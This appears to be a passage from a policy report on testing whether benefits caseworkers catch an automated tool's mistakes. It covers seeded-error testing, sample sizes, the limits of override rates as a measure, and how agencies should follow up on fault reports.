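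None of these remedies guarantees that workers will catch a tool's mistakes, so an agency needs to test whether they do. Airports test baggage screeners with pictures of weapons because real weapons are so rare that screeners could go months without seeing one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the software that adds these pictures to some X-ray images of real bags. Many countries require airports to use it, partly to identify screeners who miss too many of them. Some of the pictures look unrealistic, which can make the test less useful.

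A benefits agency could run a similar test with seeded errors. Staff would collect mistakes the tool has made, such as counting a loan from a relative as income, and create new cases that contain them. At least two experienced workers should agree on the right answer to each case. The testers would then mix these cases with others that they have confirmed the tool got right, and assign them at random across workers, times of day, and busy and quiet weeks. They would record both the share of seeded errors that workers catch and the share of correct results that workers wrongly overturn, because a worker who rejected everything would catch every error.

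Planting errors in real clients' files is risky. If workers catch 60 percent of the errors, the other 40 percent go through, and a family could lose its rent money because of a test. The agency could hold every decision with a planted error until someone corrects it, but that safeguard can fail, and the family has to wait. Even a short delay is hard to justify in an urgent service such as child protection.

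Invented clients are safer. Testers can put these clients' files into the normal queue, as long as the software cannot send letters or payments in the clients' names. But the files take up working time, and a caseworker may realise a client is fictional when nobody answers the phone. Practice sessions with closed cases avoid both problems, but people are likely to be more careful when they know someone is testing them, so the results are best read as an upper limit on how many errors workers catch on an ordinary day.

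An agency can also look for real mistakes by having experienced workers reassess a random sample of approved cases without seeing the original answer. This doesn't deceive anyone, and it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. But it is slow. If a tool is wrong in 5 percent of cases and workers catch 60 percent of its errors, reviewers would have to recheck about 1,000 cases to find roughly 20 missed errors.

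Workers should know that tests take place and how managers will use the results, but not which cases are tests. If managers punish people for missed errors, workers can protect themselves most easily by overturning more of the tool's outputs, including correct ones. Individual scores are also unreliable. A worker who catches five of eight seeded errors scores 63 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 86 percent.

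Bainbridge warned against keeping people alert by making a computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. This risk is greatest with an accurate tool. Adding 12 seeded errors a week hardly changes how reliable a tool seems if it already makes 60, but triples the number of errors workers could encounter if it makes six. Telling workers afterwards which errors were seeded would reduce the loss of trust.

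### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose workers catch 24 of 40 seeded errors, or 60 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 45 to 74 percent. If they catch half of the errors in the next round, the agency can't tell whether they have become less careful or the difference is due to chance.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the agency needs about

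7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

seeded errors in each round. For a fall from 60 to 50 percent, that is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385. Larger falls are much easier to detect.

| Share caught falls from 60% to | Seeded errors needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 50% | 385 |
| 40% | 95 |
| 30% | 40 |

A round of 40 can therefore reliably detect only a very large drop. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent takes about 1,370 examinations in each phase. Neither group of doctors in the Norwegian trial did that many, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

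Twenty caseworkers who each handle 30 cases a week handle 600 in total. If 12 of those contain a seeded error, the agency needs 32 weeks to reach 385 seeded errors, so it can measure a ten-point change about once a year. It could check for a 20-point fall every eight weeks. These figures assume that each seeded error provides independent evidence. If some workers are much more careful than others, the agency needs more errors, preferably spread over more workers.

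Comparing conditions also requires more errors. Dividing 385 errors equally among busy mornings, busy afternoons, quiet mornings and quiet afternoons gives the agency about 96 in each group, enough to detect differences of around 20 points. Time spent without a break may also matter. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour before their attention fails.

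Estimating the share of correct results that workers overturn also takes a large sample. If they overturn 20 of 400, the estimate is 5 percent, with an interval from about 3.3 to 7.6 percent. In the earlier example of a tool that is wrong in 10 percent of cases, workers who overturned 5 percent of its correct results had to catch 45 percent of its mistakes to offset the errors they introduced. If they overturn 7.6 percent, they have to catch 68 percent. An agency that had tested only 40 seeded errors would not know whether its workers were making results better or worse.

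### Why a low override rate can mislead

The software already records overrides, but counting them can't replace this testing because the override rate depends on the tool as well as on the people checking it. The table compares two imaginary services that each handle 1,000 cases.

| | Accurate tool, attentive workers | Poor tool, inattentive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool makes | 20 | 100 |
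| Errors workers catch | 18 | 20 |
| Correct results they wrongly overturn | 10 | 9 |
| Override rate | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Errors that remain | 12 | 89 |

The two services have almost identical override rates, but the second sends out more than seven times as many wrong decisions. A manager who saw only the override rates would think the services were equally good.

A fall in overrides after an upgrade is just as ambiguous, because the tool may be making fewer mistakes or workers may have stopped looking for them. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a model in which people put in less effort when the AI produces better work, so total productivity can fall if the AI still fails as often as before. An agency should therefore seed errors again after each major upgrade, even if everyone agrees that the new version is better.

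### Signs that checking has stopped

Review times can give an earlier warning than a yearly test. A worker who approves a 30-page file after 40 seconds has not read it. If such approvals become common late in the afternoon, the team probably has too many cases or needs a break.

A ticked box or a copied figure is weak evidence that a worker was paying attention. Bainbridge observed that plant managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Caosun and Aral recommend asking workers to explain their reasoning, which is harder to do without thinking. Each month, a supervisor could pick a few cases a worker approved and ask what would have changed the worker's mind. A worker who can only repeat the tool's reasons may have stopped forming her own view.

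The agency should also track what happens after a worker finds a fault. A worker who catches a seeded error may correct the case and tell nobody, so the agency should record whether she reported it. For real faults, it can log when the report arrived, who answered it, and whether anyone changed the tool. Before closing a report, staff should run the original case through the tool again to confirm the fault is gone.

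An agency can reply promptly to a report without fixing the problem. Colleen Taylor got a meeting with senior officials about Robodebt, but the scheme continued for more than two years after she retired. If an agency answers 50 reports in a year and changes the tool twice, the other 48 reports may have been mistaken, or the people who read them may have lacked the authority to act. Someone outside the team that runs the tool should reread a sample to find out. An empty log is also worrying if tests show that workers are catching errors, because they may think reporting them is a waste of time.
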